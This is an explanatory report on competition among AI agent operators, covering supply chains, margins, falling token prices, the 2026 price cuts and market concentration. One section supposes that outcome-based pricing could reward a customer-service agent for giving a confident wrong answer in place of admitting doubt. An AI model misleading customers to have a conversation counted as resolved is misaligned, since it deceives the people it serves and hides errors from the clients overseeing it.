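# Competition among AI agent operators: profit margins, safety spending and the selection of values

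## AI agent operators and the two questions about them

An AI agent is software that uses a trained AI model to carry out a task in many steps. It reads a request, takes an action such as opening a file or sending a message, checks the result and picks the next action until the task is done. An agent operator is a business that deploys agents to do tasks for customers or for itself, whether or not it built the model inside them. Operators sell services such as software repair, complaint handling and legal research. They buy computing power and access to models, and their rivals can usually buy the same.

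Competition among AI agent operators raises two questions: whether operators will have thin profits, and whether the ones that prosper will be those that drop safety measures and costly good behaviour.

### From the chip to the customer

The coding agent that Cursor sells to software developers is a good example of how several firms can be involved in one product. A developer describes a bug, often in a line or two, and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and returns the changes. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the model that Cursor built for this agent in March 2026 and names most of the firms involved.

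Cursor built that model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had published the trained parameters, so any company can host it. Cursor trained Kimi further on code, using Nvidia's B300 chips, and then applied reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good solutions) in simulated Cursor sessions. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran the model during that second phase. Moonshot confirmed the arrangement in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, calling it an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor sent updated copies of the model to Fireworks through S3, Amazon's cloud storage service.

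So the chain runs from a chipmaker (Nvidia) to cloud companies that rent out machines and storage, then to a model developer (Moonshot), a hosting company (Fireworks), the agent operator (Cursor) and the customer, and payments go in the opposite direction.

Much of that money pays for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Suppliers price it per million tokens, which are units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) lists four types of metered tokens: the text a customer sends, the text the model generates, its intermediate reasoning, and text that the model has already processed and can reuse. Suppliers steeply discount this reuse, called a cache read. An agent sends its growing record of the task back to the model at every step, so cache reads make up most of the tokens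 in a long job. The bill grows as the agent does more work. For example, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an AI legal assistant for which every question from a lawyer triggers another query to the model and another charge.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this because many firms hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for instance, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the supply chain as a network, using links among about 9,700 organisations extracted from some 13,000 public documents.

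Cursor took on more roles within months. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought it in 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Cursor was by then offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI business. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor also planned to train its models on SpaceX hardware. SpaceX would then own the machines, the model and the agent.

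Because of the purchase, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop providing models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Even without such a dispute, an operator's supplier may compete with it for customers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models this case, in which a company sells model access to application makers and also runs an application of its own.

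### Margins and mark-ups

People who argue about whether AI companies make money are often talking about different numbers. A hypothetical operator's agent handles customer complaints and resolves a million conversations a month. The operator charges $1 for each one, close to the $0.99 per outcome that Fin, a customer-service agent, lists on its price page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*. Each month the operator spends $300,000 on tokens, $100,000 on reserved servers and support staff for its clients, and $350,000 on research, sales and administration. The server and support costs stay the same if the agent resolves one conversation more or less.

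| Measure | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | Share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers | ($1,000,000 − $400,000) ÷ $1,000,000 = 60% |
| Operating margin | Share of revenue left after all running costs | ($1,000,000 − $750,000) ÷ $1,000,000 = 25% |
| Mark-up | Price minus the cost of supplying one more unit | $1.00 − $0.30 = $0.70 |

Most of the theory depends on marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Gross margin is only a rough guide to the mark-up and a very poor guide to profit. If this operator doubled its spending on research, sales and administration to $700,000, its gross margin would still be 60%, but it would lose $100,000 a month.

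Selling results also makes marginal cost harder to measure. Fin does not charge for a conversation that passes to the client's staff without an outcome, although the operator has already paid for the tokens. Salesforce (2026), which bought Fin in September, reports an average resolution rate of 76%. At that rate, an operator runs about 132 conversations for every 100 it resolves, so the 30 cents in the example would consist of about 23 cents for the successful attempt plus a share of the cost of failed ones.

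### Why price falls towards marginal cost, and what stops it

Suppose several companies host the same open-weight model. Each charges $2 per million tokens, and each spends 50 cents to supply them. A host that cuts its price to $1.90 takes customers from the others and still earns $1.40 on every sale. The others have to match it or lose their business, and then one of them cuts again. The cutting stops near 50 cents, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss. Suppose instead that the hosts tacitly agree to leave prices alone. Then a newcomer can rent machines, download the model and undercut them all. The argument needs both conditions, identical products and free entry. (Economists count an ordinary return on the owners' capital as a cost, so "no profit" in this argument does not mean that investors get nothing.)

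Hosting comes fairly close to this picture. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting companies in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them serving some of the same models. They describe steady pressure on prices and report that some hosts offer popular models free up to a limit. Most other parts of the chain are further from the textbook picture, usually because of fixed costs, differentiation, limited capacity or switching costs.

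Fixed costs matter most for model developers. As *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the distinction, training is a one-time investment and inference a continuing expense. A developer that sold tokens at marginal cost would never recover the training. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) states the condition for training a model at all:

(p − c) × U ≥ F

Here p is the price per unit of usage, c is the marginal cost, F is the cost of training, and U is the usage the developer expects over the model's life, discounted because later income is worth less. A developer that has to recover $1 billion in training costs and expects to sell a quadrillion tokens needs a mark-up of at least $1 per million tokens.

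If entry stays easy, though, new developers arrive until the mark-up only just repays the cost of training, and the operating margin falls back to near zero. An operator that rents its model doesn't bear that cost, so training gives it less reason to price above marginal cost. Cursor and Fin bear some of it because they pay for further training of their own.

Products also differ. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models held under 30% of tokens even though they were far cheaper than closed models with similar test scores. Buyers evidently see differences that the tests don't measure. Operators try to add such differences to models that anyone can download. Cursor's further training raised Kimi K2.5 from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, close to the 63.9 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fin, formerly Intercom, did something similar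 with an open-weight model that it has not named, according to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026). Fin's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, told VentureBeat that "pre-training is kind of a commodity now" and that the hard part is further training on data rivals do not have. Fin has a large source of such data because its agent was resolving two million queries a week.

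It is unclear how long such an advantage will last. Both companies are describing their own products, and Cursor wrote the benchmark on which it scores so well. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* also says that the company remains a very heavy customer of Anthropic, so its own training has not ended its reliance on the big developers. France's competition regulator thinks data is less of a barrier for specialised agents than for general ones. If that is right, a determined rival could catch up.

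When capacity is limited, by contrast, a host with no spare machines gains nothing from a price cut, because it cannot serve the customers it would win. When chips are short, the price rises to whatever the last buyer served is willing to pay. Operators then pay the owner of the scarce input an economic rent, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep that input in use. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists slow-responding supply and long development times among the features of the chip market, and puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, at 90% in 2023.

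Customers will also accept a higher price if changing supplier would mean rebuilding software, retraining staff or losing a stored history. *The Inference Bottleneck* argues that many business customers depend on a single model supplier in practice, even with several on the market, because they have built their systems around its tools. It also notes that routing software, which lets an application send its requests to any of several models, is reducing this dependence.

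Starting an AI agent business may be easier than growing one. In *AI agents* (2026), the French competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, finds lower barriers to starting an agent business than to training a model, since a newcomer can use another company's model. Growing is harder because the newcomer has to reach users, whose histories are stored with its rivals, and pay for inference, which costs more as use rises. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the market by the regulator's count.

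The usual measure of such concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of every firm's squared market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. If the three leaders split 84% evenly, they would contribute 3 × 28², or 2,352, and any uneven split would give more. The US Merger Guidelines of 2023 classified markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But the French count includes general assistants used by huge numbers of consumers, so it is weak evidence of, for example, how many firms compete to handle a retailer's complaints.

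### Two questions, not one

The profit question is whether competition will push operators' operating margins close to zero. The other question is whether, under competition, operators that spend less on safety or let their agents behave worse will grow at the expense of those that do neither.

It's easy to treat an answer to one question as an answer to the other. Suppose the invented operator pays five cents per conversation for a person to check a sample of the agent's answers. It can afford this if its operating profit is 25 cents per conversation, but at three cents the check makes it lose money, and a rival without the check survives. This holds only if clients won't pay extra for checked answers, the law doesn't require the rival to check too, and the check saves less than five cents in refunds and lawsuits. If any of these conditions fails, a thin margin need not reduce safety.

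The airline industry, for example, keeps only a few per cent of its revenue as profit even in good years, yet flying with a large carrier is still one of the safest ways to travel. Regulators can ground an airline that skimps on maintenance, and they hold its competitors to the same rules.

A comfortable income does not guarantee care either. Pacific Gas and Electric had a monopoly on piped gas in most of northern California and a rate of return set by the state, so no competitor was forcing it to cut corners. Yet one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section of pipe from 1956 and the company's failure to find it over the following decades.

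The second question remains open even when competing operators have high profit margins. Whatever the general level of profit, an operator that skips the five-cent check earns five cents more than its careful rival and can spend the difference on advertising or a lower price. Whether it then beats that rival depends on what customers notice.

The worry about profit often comes with a comparison to the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus reasoned that when wages rise above what a family needs to live, more children survive. The extra workers compete for jobs on limited land, food grows more slowly than the population, and wages fall to bare subsistence, where the population stops growing. In the AI version, copies of agents replace children and computing power replaces land. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so copies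 could multiply until each earns only enough to pay for the computing that runs it.

### Safety spending and costly behaviour

"Safety" covers two sorts of cost, and competition may affect them differently. The first is safety spending, which pays for work around the agent, such as testing it before release, monitoring it in use and having people review its output. Cursor, for example, built a system that filters what its agents can reach on the internet during training. Fin sells its clients monitoring tools in a package that starts at $99 a month. These costs appear in a budget, and a manager can cut them without changing the agent.

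Costly behaviour is what the agent itself does, such as refusing a request, admitting that it is unsure, or declining to mislead a customer into buying. The operator isn't billed for this behaviour, but it can leave tasks unfinished and lose sales. Much of it comes from the model developer's training, so an operator may inherit it without having chosen it. The two sorts of cost can overlap. When Cursor compared models on a public coding test, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of GPT-5.4's tasks, and Cursor scored each as zero. OpenAI pays for the filters as a safety measure, but they make the model look slightly weaker to a buyer reading the results.

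Fin's price list shows how a payment rule can make honesty less profitable. Fin earns nothing if the agent admits doubt and passes the customer to a member of staff, unless the client has set up that handover as a procedure, in which case Fin earns the usual $0.99. But Fin can still earn $0.99 if the agent gives a confident wrong answer and the customer gives up, because a conversation counts as resolved when the customer asks for no further help. That doesn't mean Fin trains its agent to bluff. A client can catch the wrong answers and take its business elsewhere, but only if it reads the transcripts.

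## How far the price of running AI models has fallen

"The price of AI" can mean three things, and they have moved in different directions. The price of a fixed level of ability, such as answering science questions as well as the best model of 2023, has fallen steeply. The average price customers pay per token hardly changed in 2025, because customers kept moving to better models. Using the best model available has become more expensive by some measures, because newer models write far more text before they answer.

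The relevant number depends on what an operator sells. An agent that sorts invoices needs about the same ability every year, so its operator can buy that ability for less each year. A coding agent competes with rivals that adopt each new model, so its operator may have to keep paying for the best. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter in 2025 used models close to the best available, while people used much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

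### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published influential estimates of the fall in price in 2025. Its researchers used six tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation. For each test they chose milestones, such as GPT-4's score, and recorded the cheapest model at each date that matched or beat each milestone. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price, which gives a constant rate of decline per year.

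The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. In March 2023, reaching that score required GPT-4 itself, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 beat it for 12 cents per million. Across all the performance milestones, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

The top of that range should be treated with caution. One of the steepest declines was in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, which fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December. This 62-fold fall over seven months is based on only four models. Converting it to an annual rate of several hundredfold assumes that prices would have kept falling at the same speed for another five months.

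Demirer and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They grouped the models on OpenRouter by their combined score on eight tests and tracked the lowest price in each group. The price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year.

A later study found a much slower decline. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it costs to run a whole test, multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They kept the models that offered the best value when they appeared, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted this equation:

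log(cost) = a + b × score + g × time

The term b × score accounts for better models costing more, so g measures how fast the cost falls at a given score. The scores are first stretched so that going from 95% to 97% counts for more than going from 50% to 52%. For the science questions, g is about −1.67 a year, which means the cost falls by a factor of 5.3 every year. The factor was 11.7 for competition mathematics and 4.7 for a coding test, but the coding test had so few models that the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means that prices rose, so the coding data can't rule out an increase.

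Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why this rate is so far below Epoch AI's median of 50-fold a year: they count the tokens that newer models use, their data begin after what may have been an unusually fast early period, and they have almost ten times as many models per test. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's data, because the median rose to 200-fold a year when its researchers dropped everything before January 2024. The first reason is stronger, because Epoch AI had left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text and so use the most tokens.

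Gundlach and colleagues averaged over strong and weak models to get their headline figures. When they sorted models by science score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Epoch AI's rates therefore seem plausible for abilities that models had only recently gained, but much too high for abilities that were already cheap.

More recently, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) estimates that the company's small model GPT-5.6 Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at 6% of the cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. OpenAI sells the model and chose the tasks, but its figure falls between the academic estimates.

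### The average price paid

These price declines did not necessarily lower customers' bills. Demirer and colleagues averaged the prices of all models, weighting each by the number of tokens customers bought. Through 2025 the average price of input stayed near $1 per million tokens, and output moved between about $2 and $4. Customers got better models for about the same price, as the typical token came from a model that scored 0.30 on the combined tests in January and 0.44 by the end of the year. These average prices leave out discounts for cache reads, so agent operators probably paid less.

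In 2026 the average cost per token did fall at Vercel, which routes requests to many models as OpenRouter does. Vercel reported a drop to 43.3% of the April level, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Total spending on the service still rose. Lower list prices must account for part of the drop. If Vercel's figure includes cache reads, a shift towards agent work would also lower the average, even without price cuts.

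Whether cheaper tokens increase total spending depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of one, a small price cut leaves total spending unchanged, and above one it increases spending. Enthusiasts for AI investment often cite this second case, calling it the Jevons paradox after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

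Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above one, using day-to-day differences in price between companies that host the same model. But when one host cuts its price, some of its new business comes from other hosts and doesn't add to total demand. The whole market should therefore respond less to price, and they conclude that the paradox is unlikely to operate in the short run. They also warn that they cannot fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices. And daily data can't capture demand from a company that builds a new product two years later because tokens have become cheap. Vercel's growth in spending doesn't settle the question either, because models improved over the same months and customers would have bought more even at the old price.

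### The price of using the best model

List prices for the top models have fallen slowly. Epoch AI's figure of $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 is an average that weights input tokens three to one over output tokens. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $20 on the same basis. The price of OpenAI's flagship therefore fell by a little less than half in three and a half years, while the ability that GPT-4 had in 2023 became practically free.

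The flagship also uses more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold, but one more percentage point on the test takes a hundred times as much computing, so matching the record costs ten times as much as before. Only five to seven models held the record on each test, so the range rests on few data points. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending, whereas scores in coding and mathematics improved almost as fast on a fixed budget as without one.

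The cost of a task can rise even when the price per token stays the same. Anthropic charged the same per token for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but the newer model cost 30% to 40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*.

### The price cuts of 2026

Until recently, companies that sell closed models seldom changed a model's price after launch. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models changed price in 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were sold, and their successors often launched at the same price.

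OpenAI and Anthropic both abandoned this habit in the summer of 2026. The table lists prices per million tokens, mostly from Woolf's timeline. The companies' announcements confirm several of them, and Willison quotes OpenAI's original prices for the GPT-5.6 models.

| Date | Model | Compared with | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | Its own launch price | $1 → $0.20 | $6 → $1.20 | $0.10 → $0.02 |
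| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own launch price | $2, no change | $10, no change | $0.20, no change |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own launch price | $5 → $4 | $30 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | $10, no change | $50, no change | $1 → $0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 → $2 | $20 → $10 | $0.40 → $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 → $0.10 | $1.20 → $0.50 | $0.02 → $0.01 |
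| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | $5 → $4 | $25 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | $2, no change | $10, no change | $0.20 → $0.10 |

Sonnet 5 is in the table because Anthropic launched it in June at a temporary discount, then cancelled the planned price rise on 10 August. OpenAI's August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol was also temporary. It was due to last three months, but after one month OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at half the discounted price. Between late June and late September, every price for OpenAI's Luna models fell by about 90%. Prices for its Sol models fell by 60% on input, 67% on output and 80% on cache reads.

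A cheaper new model is a bargain only if it works as well as the old one. Woolf judged GPT-6 Sol a disappointment, and OpenAI replaced it within a week with GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the new model as nearly matching Astra at a fifth of Astra's standard token prices.

The cache column matters most to agent operators. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, reports that Anthropic says cache reads make up most of the cost of agent and coding work. Woolf puts them at 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token spending, and estimates that the cut to Fable's cache price would make the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. That saving looks too high if the 96% to 99% is a share of tokens rather than dollars. In a hypothetical job where 98% of the tokens are cache reads, 1.5% are new input and 0.5% are output, a million tokens cost $1.38 at Fable 5's prices and about $0.65 at Fable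 5.1's, a saving of 53%.

Some prices rose in the same months. In June OpenAI's best general model cost $5 for input and $30 for output, and in September Astra cost more, at $10 and $50. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 25% more than the normal input rate for text it writes to the cache. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that this holds at the default setting and that the model costs more at maximum effort.

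Hosted open-weight models can also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that the lowest available price of some models rose over time, usually because the cheapest hosts had stopped offering older models. They excluded these increases from their estimates because they wanted to measure technical progress. An operator whose agent relied on such a model would still have had to pay more or switch models.

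### Why prices fell

Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which comes to about 9% over the three months of price cuts in 2026.

Better algorithms and smaller models explain more of the fall, and their effects are hard to separate. In 2021 GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, cost $60 per million tokens. By 2024 Llama 3.2, a model with about 3 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge and cost 8 cents per million tokens, according to Epoch AI's data. A small model needs much less computing per token, but making one that good took better training methods and data. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one, or build a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues count all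 of this as algorithmic progress.

To separate technology from profit, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can host these, so they assume that hosts charge little more than their costs and that a fall in price must come from technology. Among the open models that offered the best value, prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on the mathematics. Removing the gain from hardware leaves about 3-fold a year for algorithms. When closed models were included, prices fell faster, by 5.3-fold a year on science and 11.7-fold on mathematics. These rates are 1.2 and 2.5 times the open-model rates, which they interpret as a sign that profit margins on closed models were shrinking.

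This method is clever but fragile. The number of hosts more than tripled during 2025, so hosts' margins may also have shrunk, in which case part of the 3-fold gain would have come from competition rather than technology. The result also depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model in their data, not just those that were good value, the gain from algorithms on the science questions disappeared. Epoch AI thought that lower margins might explain some of the fall in prices but found no clear evidence of this.

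The price cuts of 2026 offer better clues, especially Luna's. On 30 July OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, less than five weeks after announcing the model. The model was the same, so a smaller or better-trained one can't explain the cut. OpenAI attributed it to efficiency. Its engineers had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the software that runs its models, which helped to reduce serving costs by 20%, and further experiments had raised the efficiency of generating tokens by more than 15%. If both gains applied to Luna in full, they would lower its cost by about 30%. That would cover the 20% price cut OpenAI made the same day to Terra, its mid-range model, but falls far short of Luna's 80%.

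OpenAI also mentions "years of improvements" in how it builds and serves models. But most of those years came before June, when it set Luna's price at $1. The most likely explanation is that Luna started with a large mark-up and OpenAI gave up most of it.

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models as a reason for the cuts. DeepSeek had been selling V4 Flash since April at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. OpenAI published a chart of quality against cost per task with its announcement, and Woolf notes that at the old price Luna would have lost to another DeepSeek model, V4 Pro.

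The evidence on Opus 5.5 is more mixed. Anthropic said that it "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5", which is plausible for a new model and would let Anthropic lower the price without reducing its margin. But *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI released their cheaper models within hours of each other. Competition may therefore have influenced the prices, since a company can change a price in minutes but can't build a model in an afternoon. A week later, OpenAI set the cache price of GPT-6.1 Sol at 5% of its input price, the same ratio Anthropic had chosen for Opus 5.5.

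Efficiency and rivalry together explain most of these cuts. Efficiency determines how far a company can lower its price without losing money, and rivalry determines how much of the saving it has to pass on to customers. In 2025 the big developers could keep a saving until the next model came out, but by September 2026 they were passing savings on within weeks.

It is harder to establish whether either company sells below cost, because neither has published what it costs to serve a million tokens of any of these models. A developer may charge enough to cover the computing behind each token but too little to recover the cost of training, and many young companies do something like this on purpose. If it charged less than the computing costs, every extra customer would add to its losses, especially customers running agents, which use a great many tokens. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is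 Heating Up* (2026) notes that both companies need to show investors a sustainable business before they sell shares to the public, which would make steady losses on each sale awkward to defend.

A developer's gross margin would help show whether a price cut came from greater efficiency or from accepting a lower margin. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $1 and spends 40 cents to serve them, then halves its price. It still keeps 60% of its revenue if its cost has also halved, but only 20% if the cost is still 40 cents. A company-wide margin can mislead, however, because a developer can lose money on a cheap model like Luna and make it back on an expensive one like Astra.

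It would also help to know how many tokens a chip produces per hour before and after a price cut. Only the developer knows this for a closed model, but an outsider can run an open-weight model on the same chips as the hosts and compare the cost of renting them with what the hosts charge. If hosts' prices fall faster than that cost, their margins are shrinking.

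## Who earns a margin, from chipmakers to agent operators

In late 2026, most of the profit went to companies near the top of the supply chain, according to company accounts. Nvidia kept over half of its revenue as profit. Anthropic made a modest profit or a small loss, depending on what is counted. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Cursor, the best-known independent agent operator, had sold itself to SpaceX after long serving customers at a loss.

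### Chips and computing power

Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in net income on $115.8 billion of revenue in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, or 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Net income comes after tax and can include investment gains, so this figure doesn't match an operating margin exactly, but the gap in profitability between Nvidia and its customers' customers is far too wide for the difference to matter.

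Cloud computing is also a concentrated business. The OECD estimates that the three largest cloud companies held 74% of the world market in 2023, and attributes this partly to high capital needs and customers' reluctance to switch providers. Demand has grown greatly since then. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital equipment in 2025, and the brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

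Anthropic's draft prospectus for a share sale listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It also listed up to $86 billion for the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and over $160 billion for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, which Anthropic buys through Broadcom. Nvidia therefore has at least one serious rival in selling AI chips. Google gains from both the cloud contract and the chips, and it also competes with Anthropic in developing AI models.

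### Model developers

The same prospectus describes a developer's finances in unusual detail. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) takes most of the figures below from the version that Anthropic filed on 2 November. The computing share comes from Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), an article on a small business site.

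| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes staff pay in shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The donation charge is unusual, but paying staff in shares is a real cost to the company's owners. Removing only the donation charge gives a third-quarter profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, the same percentage Anthropic earned in the second quarter before any adjustment. So its margin was positive in both quarters, but much smaller than 15% or 19%.

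The two percentages imply that Anthropic's computing bill rose from about $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so 79 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went on computing. About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill paid for short-term capacity. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and that its own data centres will gradually replace it. Neither account separates the computing that serves customers from the computing that trains new models, so nobody can calculate a gross margin from these figures.

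The filing also shows the effect of price competition. Anthropic attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters to contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions. If customers had bought just as much without those reductions, the adjusted margin would have been about 18%. They would probably have bought less, so 18% is an upper limit. But Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model on 22 September, eight days before the quarter closed, so most of the effect of that cut will appear in the next set of accounts.

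OpenAI, by contrast, had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but accounting choices are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Developers can make losses like these and still sell tokens above cost, since the same revenue has to cover training. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives an example of how large the mark-up on a new kind of model can be. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full reasoning model. In early 2025 DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du argues that o1's high price must have reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning for 55 cents if it were inherently expensive. This assumes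 that DeepSeek made money at that price and that the two models needed similar amounts of computing, and Du doesn't show either. But R1's price was 96% lower, so the mark-up on o1 could still have been large even if both assumptions are somewhat off.

### How many developers compete

The OECD's 2026 brief has the most optimistic evidence on competition among developers. It plots models by price and by score on common tests, and calls the line showing the best performance available at each price the AI economic frontier. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and few models stay on it for more than a few months. The number of developers making language models for work such as reasoning and coding also rose, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

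A company on the frontier offers the best deal at some price, which may be very low. A developer can get there with a tiny model that earns almost nothing. The measure is therefore useful for judging whether newcomers can build competitive models, but it is a poor guide to who makes money. The OECD itself still calls the market "highly oligopolistic".

Du estimates market shares and finds that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the same period, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. These figures are less reliable than they look, because Du had no sales data for each company and used a proxy for market share that the paper does not explain. A proxy based on the number of models, for instance, would produce very different shares from one based on revenue.

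Du also calls the 2026 market moderately concentrated, using an old threshold of 2,500. Under the current threshold of 1,800, a score of 2,086 is still highly concentrated. OpenAI's 34% share alone would account for 1,156 points.

Actual use gives a better measure of concentration, though only for one marketplace, OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues calculated the concentration index for each kind of work from the tokens OpenRouter processed during 2025. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, about what a market with two or three equal firms would score, and translation scored nearly 8,000. The marketplace as a whole was much less concentrated because different developers led in different kinds of work.

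For an agent operator, the figure for its own line of work matters more. A company that sells a coding agent gains little from someone else's good translation model.

But the leaders changed often. Anthropic had half of all tokens at its peak in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took a large share from both in late August. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them had existed in February. A developer in this market can lose a strong position within two quarters, so it is risky to recover training costs slowly.

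### Hosts of open-weight models

Companies that host open-weight models have the least protection from competition. A new host needs machines and some software, much of it free. That helps explain how the number of hosts on OpenRouter reached 90 by December 2025, although this count includes any that later left.

However, the number of hosts varies widely by model. In late 2025, 14 popular open-weight models each had at least ten hosts, while 137 others had only one. Even hosts of the same model charged quite different prices. Demirer and colleagues found that faster hosts charged more, so a host can earn extra from good engineering. They also found that some hosts took over five times as long as the quickest one to begin a reply. In the same marketplace, Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between a model's number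 of hosts and its lowest price.

These studies measured prices, not hosts' costs, so the case for thin margins here is indirect. It rests on easy entry, frequent price changes and free offers. The hosts also share little revenue. Nagle and Yue found that closed models accounted for over 95% of spending through OpenRouter, which left less than 5% for dozens of hosts.

### Why buyers pay more for closed models

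That division of spending is strange, because open-weight models are far cheaper. After allowing for test scores, age and a few other features, Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87% less than closed ones, which they round up to 90% elsewhere. They describe the open-weight share of tokens as consistently below 30%, but in their weekly data it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% in December.

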